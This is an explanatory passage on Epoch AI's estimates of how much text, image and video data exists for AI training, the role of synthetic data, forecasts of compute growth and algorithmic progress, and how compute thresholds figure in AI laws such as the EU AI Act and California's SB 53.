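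All these dates mark when a single training run would use the whole effective stock, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from an end to progress. Developers could keep the amount of text fixed and build larger models, which Epoch calls undertraining. Under a simple model that assumes 300 trillion tokens, undertraining brings at most the improvement that 100 times more compute would bring with unlimited data. Reaching that improvement requires 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress slows for three to six years before levelling off.

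New human text would help less. Ten million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages might bring the raw stock of text to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would delay the date it runs out by only about a year and a half. Using them would also violate people's privacy, and the data is split among rival companies.

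### Images, video and sound

Epoch AI's 2030 report extended the estimate to images, video and audio. It put the internet's stock at about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens. That adds about 440 trillion tokens to the roughly 500 trillion of text. Public audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more. The report says images and video might triple the data and allow training runs ten times as large, but by its central figures they would only roughly double the data, which allows about 3.5 times as much compute.

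The estimate of 22 tokens per image is very uncertain, and the report's range runs from 2 to 290. The low end comes from a study that measured how much information a 32-by-32-pixel image gives a model beyond its caption, which was equivalent to two or three words. The high end comes from software that compresses an image into a short code that a model can process. One such system needs the equivalent of 290 text tokens per image, while a newer one needs 22, though for small images. The code's length is also a poor measure of how much a language model learns from the image. At 2 tokens per image, all the world's images and video would add less than a tenth to the stock of text, while at 290 they would add more than ten times that stock.

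After allowing for filtering, repetition and growth of the web, the report arrives at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. (Elsewhere it gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which fits the compute figures better.) The top of the range takes generous assumptions:

- The web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- Images and seconds of video total 40 trillion, at 100 tokens each, for another 4 quadrillion.
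- The stock doubles by 2030, and developers keep 20% of it.
- They train on what remains ten times over.

Multiplying these figures gives 24 quadrillion tokens. The trend projects a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030, which would need about 800 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. That is within the estimated range but above its low end. The run would probably need a lot of image and video data as well, and the report found little research on how much training on such data improves a model's command of language.

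### Text written by models

Models can also write training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI left such synthetic data out of its range because the evidence was mixed, but it did estimate what the data might cost.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute used for its current one, which has N parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. The old model's ordinary output isn't good enough to train on, but earlier Epoch research found that letting a model reason step by step improves its answers about as much as tenfold training compute, while using ten times as much compute to produce them. Generating a token normally takes 2N FLOP, so generating a good enough one takes 20N. Generating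 the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which roughly doubles the total.

If training compute grows 4x a year, needing twice as much compute causes a delay of six months, which is short given that the supply of text becomes unlimited. This assumes the new model learns as much from the reasoned answers as from human text of the same quality. In 2024 nobody had shown this for the pretraining of a frontier model.

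The main objection to synthetic data is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones, rare features of the original human text disappear and the output becomes uniform and unrealistic. Epoch's researchers replied that where a computer can check answers, as in mathematics and programming, developers can generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones, so errors don't build up. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. In other fields, they said, developers can limit the damage by mixing in human text, as several experiments had shown.

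Training on checkable answers is the stronger reply, but it covers only some of what people want from a language model. For essays or research papers, another model has to judge the quality. The 2030 report argued that judging is easier than writing, but conceded that with an imperfect judge the gains may level off however much compute goes into generating more candidates. Mixing human text with model-generated text reduces the amount of human text needed, but some is still required.

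### Where things stand

Published training set sizes grew at the projected pace for at least a year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, growth of 2.4x a year would give 36 trillion in April 2025. That month Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, including some text written by its earlier models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images and video. At the same rate, training sets would reach about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, but the leading American labs don't publish their figures.

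Many frontier models probably need much less text. A training run of 1e26 FLOP is larger than those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. It needs only 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, or about 40 trillion with fivefold overtraining, so text is not scarce for models of that size.

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2026 that, for the very largest models, the shortage will come sooner and be worse than the Chinchilla rule implies. Most of these are now mixture-of-experts (or sparse) models, which get more out of the same compute but need more text for each active parameter. Nesov estimated from published experiments that the best ratio is about 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, and 240 for one that uses a thirtieth. He assumed that developers have 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text.

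| Year of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 160 trillion | none |
| 2027 | 6e27 | 350 trillion | 1.75x |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 900 trillion | 4.5x |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 | 3,000 trillion | 15x |

Nesov's estimate of the supply is about the same as Epoch's. Keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion tokens of good text before repetition, half of his 200 trillion. He differs on demand, because he uses a ratio of 240 tokens per parameter. That is twelve times the Chinchilla figure, so the same compute calls for √12 ≈ 3.5 times as much data. Epoch had warned in a note to its 2030 report that sparse models could use up the stock with a tenth of the compute or less, but set the problem aside because researchers had a poor understanding of how such models scale.

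He doesn't expect progress to stop either. To make up for the shortfall, his 2028 model is trained on the data 2.1 times and has 2.1 times as many active parameters as would otherwise be best. Developers could also choose less sparse models, which need less data. Progress slows later in his projection, where the step from the 2028 model to the 2031 one is about a third smaller than the step from 2026 to 2028. The size of the supply is a guess, since outsiders don't know how much data the labs have collected.

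#### Getting more from the same text

Researchers have meanwhile looked for better ways to train when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With standard methods, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made predictions worse, because the models memorised the training text. Epoch's allowance for repetition is based on a formula that does not account for this effect. Muennighoff and colleagues, who developed the formula, knew of the problem and left most of the affected runs out of their fit. This matters little for the 2024 paper, which allows for only moderate repetition, but it casts more doubt on the ten passes at the top of the 2030 report's range.

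Kim and colleagues then got around this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result their method could reach with unlimited compute. The method needn't take much compute to use, because a single model could learn to imitate eight averaged ones, keeping 83% of the gain at an eighth of their combined size.

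If that factor held for frontier models, it would be worth about two years of growth in training sets. But 200 million tokens is only about a millionth of the stock. The researchers' projections suggest that the gain persists with more data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) has since provided rules for adjusting weight decay and the number of models as compute grows. It tests the rules on runs up to 12 times larger than those used to fit them, again at a very small scale, with 100 million tokens.

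Text can also run short in one language or subject while remaining plentiful in others. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the usual formulas to cases where a developer repeats the scarce text and mixes it with the rest. Here too, developers can use synthetic data instead of repeating text.

Better selection of text may matter more than Villalobos and colleagues thought in 2024, when they considered it not very promising because published gains were modest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in datasets had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, compared with only 3.7 times for improvements in models and training methods. Their largest runs used just 1e19 FLOP, and the newer datasets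 drew on wider collection as well as better filtering. Even so, counting tokens clearly leaves out much of what makes a dataset useful.

#### Progress without more text

If a data shortage were already holding back the leading labs, their new models should be improving only slowly at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of this ability for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to Kaplan, the error of Anthropic's models has been falling too.

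Part of the acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. OpenAI also measured the error on its own code, and synthetic data works well for programming. The figures are good evidence that pretraining has not stalled, but weaker evidence that ordinary prose is still plentiful.

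Labs have also moved effort to reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on new prose. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of capability sped up around the time labs began using more reinforcement learning. Labs also started giving models more compute to reason with in the same few months, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two possible causes. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

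## How the estimates are used in debates about AI progress and regulation

### Large gains by 2030

Epoch AI's figures appear most often in arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may arrive by about 2030. In a well-known version, *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used Epoch's estimates to trace the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He then added gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let a developer get the same result with less compute. He expected each to grow about 3.2x a year and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, was more cautious in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He expected the inputs to AI to grow quickly until about 2030, when money, power and chips would become scarce,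 so he thought that either AGI would arrive by around then or progress would slow considerably.

The argument for a large jump in AI ability by 2030 requires that a training run of 2e29 FLOP be feasible, that a company pay for it, and that using 10,000 times GPT-4's compute improve ability as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. Epoch studied feasibility in detail and found it likely, but mostly assumed that someone would pay. The expected size of the jump is based on an analogy with the past, and nobody has a formula for predicting abilities from compute. In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but not what new things it will be able to do.

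The analogy also leaves out improvements in algorithms, so it may understate the gains by 2030. Compute grows 10,000-fold both in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and in the seven years from GPT-4 to 2030. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year throughout, it multiplies the effect of that compute by about 80 in the first period, for a total of about 800,000, and by about 2,200 in the second, for a total of about 22 million.

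Progress since GPT-4 supports the forecast of large gains more than it supports the reasoning behind that forecast. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 but took less than five times its estimated compute, so large gains evidently don't require a training run 10,000 times as big as GPT-4's.

Some recent forecasts of very fast progress barely depend on larger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from evidence that Anthropic's models are speeding up its research. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a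 year. Epoch's work on power and chips can neither support nor refute this extrapolation, because so little new hardware could be built in a year.

### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov used similar figures in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) to argue that a slowdown was coming. He compared the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 chips, with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power would grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, but most of this growth would come from higher spending. The Abilene cluster would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and at the same pace a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible. He thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had passed enough important capability thresholds by then.

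Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 1.39x a year, which Nesov rounded to 1.4x. A commenter on his essay preferred to count chips instead of dollars, and expected chip production to grow 1.3x a year and chip speed 1.2x, for combined growth of 1.56x a year.

| | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
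| While spending rises | 3.55x | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| Afterwards, by Nesov's estimate | 1.4x | 6.8 years | 23 years |
| Afterwards, by the commenter's estimate | 1.56x | 5.2 years | 17 years |

Compute would therefore take roughly three to four times as long to grow by any given factor. The commenter suggested that chip makers might also cut their profit margins. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would shorten the 23 years by less than three.

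Epoch's researchers expect a similar slowdown. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and spending then grows only 20% a year. With chips improving 1.4x a year, compute would then grow about 1.7x a year, down from 4.6x. Epoch's price trend supports Nesov's estimate of how sharp the slowdown would be. The trend doesn't show when spending will level off, and companies' revenue in 2026 makes a $140 billion cluster look more affordable than it did when Nesov wrote.

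Slower growth in compute does not necessarily slow AI progress equally. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the time horizon, the evaluation nonprofit METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. They noted that time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They also assumed that compute spending funds research into better algorithms, and derived that the two growth rates must be proportional. If so, cutting compute growth to a third would also cut time horizon growth to a third. But their model does not allow for Cotra's concern that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more hardware.

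Even if Nesov is right about compute, AI progress might not slow right away. Another commenter guessed that a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would not obviously slow progress until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to make good use of the hardware they already have.

### The data wall

Others expected developers to run out of training text before they ran out of money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end. Compute keeps growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached peak data. He said developers would have to turn to AI agents, synthetic data and the use of more compute when models answer.

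The estimates by Villalobos and colleagues support part of this, but they project that a single training run would not use all human text until around 2028. A general shortage of text therefore can't explain why pretraining seemed to be stalling in late 2024, though a shortage of some especially useful kinds might have contributed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths* that companies were close to the limits of high-quality data and that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI. But in December 2024, they and Benedikt Ströbl wrote that it was too early to say whether scaling was over, as some had declared, and that industry insiders had a poor record of predicting such things.

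The prediction error of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. According to Cotra and Denain, it then began falling by 0.156 a year. If OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining during the slow period, as gw argues, the apparent limit to scaling was an engineering problem.

Meanwhile, labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, much as Sutskever had predicted, and capabilities grew faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving rapidly.

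Nesov had doubted that reinforcement learning could do this for long. He cited an experiment in which reasoning models beat the models they were trained from when each had a few attempts at a problem, but lost when each had many. The crossover came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The result suggested that the training only made models more reliable at things they could already do. Being right on the first try is still very useful in practice, since users often can't tell which of 400 answers is correct.

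### How much of the progress comes from compute?

In 2024 Epoch AI attributed to scale about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Both can be right, since they describe different periods and Kaplan was judging partly from his own company's models, but it's hard to say what either share means.

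One way to define it is by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If both grow exponentially, compute's share of the total is:

log(compute growth) / [log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth)]

The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of this differ widely. Earlier work, using data from 2012 to 2023, put the growth at about 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no single test covers them all, and separates the gains that came with more training compute from those that did not. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year.

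*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate of 16x to 60x a year. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. If the first model to reach a given level was trained inefficiently, the next one to reach it seems to show a huge advance.

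With compute growing 4.5x a year, the middle of Epoch's range, the shares are:

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3x | 58% |
| 6x | 46% |
| 16x | 35% |
| 60x | 27% |

Most of these estimates also rely on Epoch's figures for training compute. If those figures are too high for recent models, as Kaplan suggests, efficiency has improved more than the estimates show.

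A deeper problem is that an algorithm's benefit can depend on the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other published improvements contributed less than another factor of ten. They then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on their work and adds that developers kept making a mistake that wasted compute until they switched to the Chinchilla rule in 2022.

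Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how scaling up a new method affects measurements of its efficiency gain. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is about 3.3x. But if the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that they save only 2.5x. Davidson argues that this bias is small when companies measure every few months, because compute grows little in between. The bias can be much larger in comparisons that span a decade.

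The dependence also runs the other way, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. This is why Kaplan could also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending has been doing, software progress speeds up by 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9x with no extra labour. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. The exponents are assumptions, but it seems right that gains from better algorithms may still have taken a great deal of compute to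 find.

The acceleration at OpenAI is ambiguous for the same reason. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute should lower a model's prediction error more and more slowly, so a sevenfold speed-up needs another cause, which could be better algorithms, better data, a sudden increase in training compute or a combination. The progress shown by Anthropic's Mythos is similarly ambiguous. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was also about five times larger. An unusual jump in size would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run rate.

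It isn't clear that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began improving faster when their prediction did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

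Epoch's two-thirds estimate therefore reasonably summarizes the years when companies were scaling up from very small models. It is a poor basis for predicting how much the next doubling of compute will improve models, or how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the California law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

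By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European compute threshold. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model it found above the Californian threshold. To forecast how many more models would exceed these thresholds, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run and assumed that the sizes of other models would be distributed below it much as they had been in the past. It counted only new training runs, so it did not include reasoning models built on existing models as separate entries. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies spend and how many of them compete near the frontier.

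| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

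Anthropic's disclosure suggests the opposite problem, that a threshold may miss models that matter. It also makes the conservative count for 2027 more plausible than it looked, though other companies may have trained many models above the threshold without saying so. Outsiders can't settle this, because even the estimates Epoch is most confident in can be off by a factor of three. A model it puts at 2e26 FLOP could be below 1e26, so regulators have to rely on developers' own records.

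SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, as Kaplan's figure does, so the Claude models he described fall below its threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer and, if its revenue is high enough, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the requirement to publish a safety report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold. Many of the smaller Claude models could still exceed Europe's threshold, which is ten times lower.

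The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. If they become six times more efficient each year, a model as capable as one that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today would need 1.7e25 next year and under 3e24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this when SB 53 passed. It also noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the law's threshold even though they had been much easier to hijack than similar American models in government tests.

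Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem for international agreements. In a thread about Anthropic's figures, backslashN pointed out that many proposals for slowing AI rely on monitoring large clusters, on the assumption that small ones can't produce anything dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 1e26 FLOP to match it. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but the same reasoning implies that the compute needed will keep falling as methods improve.

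One advantage of regulating by compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas tests of a model's abilities have to wait until there is a model to test. A threshold of 1e26 FLOP also spares universities and small developers, because a training run that size costs over $100 million. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and then decide what to require on other grounds. Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also reports a worry that companies will keep their models just under the threshold to avoid regulation.

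Hooker's objection is decisive against a threshold that nobody revises, but weaker when regulators can update the threshold or cover models that fall below it. The European Commission can do both. California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the state's definitions need updating. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but it would not cover older levels of capability as they became cheap enough for many more developers to reach.

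Some newer proposals don't depend on the size of a single training run. In November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline standards covering all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and development. Pachocki proposed that labs agree to limit how well their models predict text until they can monitor the models better. Such a limit would account for better algorithms but not for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that labs would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

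In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead that each company log all its computing by purpose and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of computing it uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. Logging would cover the experiments that single-run thresholds miss, but it would also be easier to cheat, since a company could label capabilities research as something else. They concede that basic logging would be too unreliable, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.
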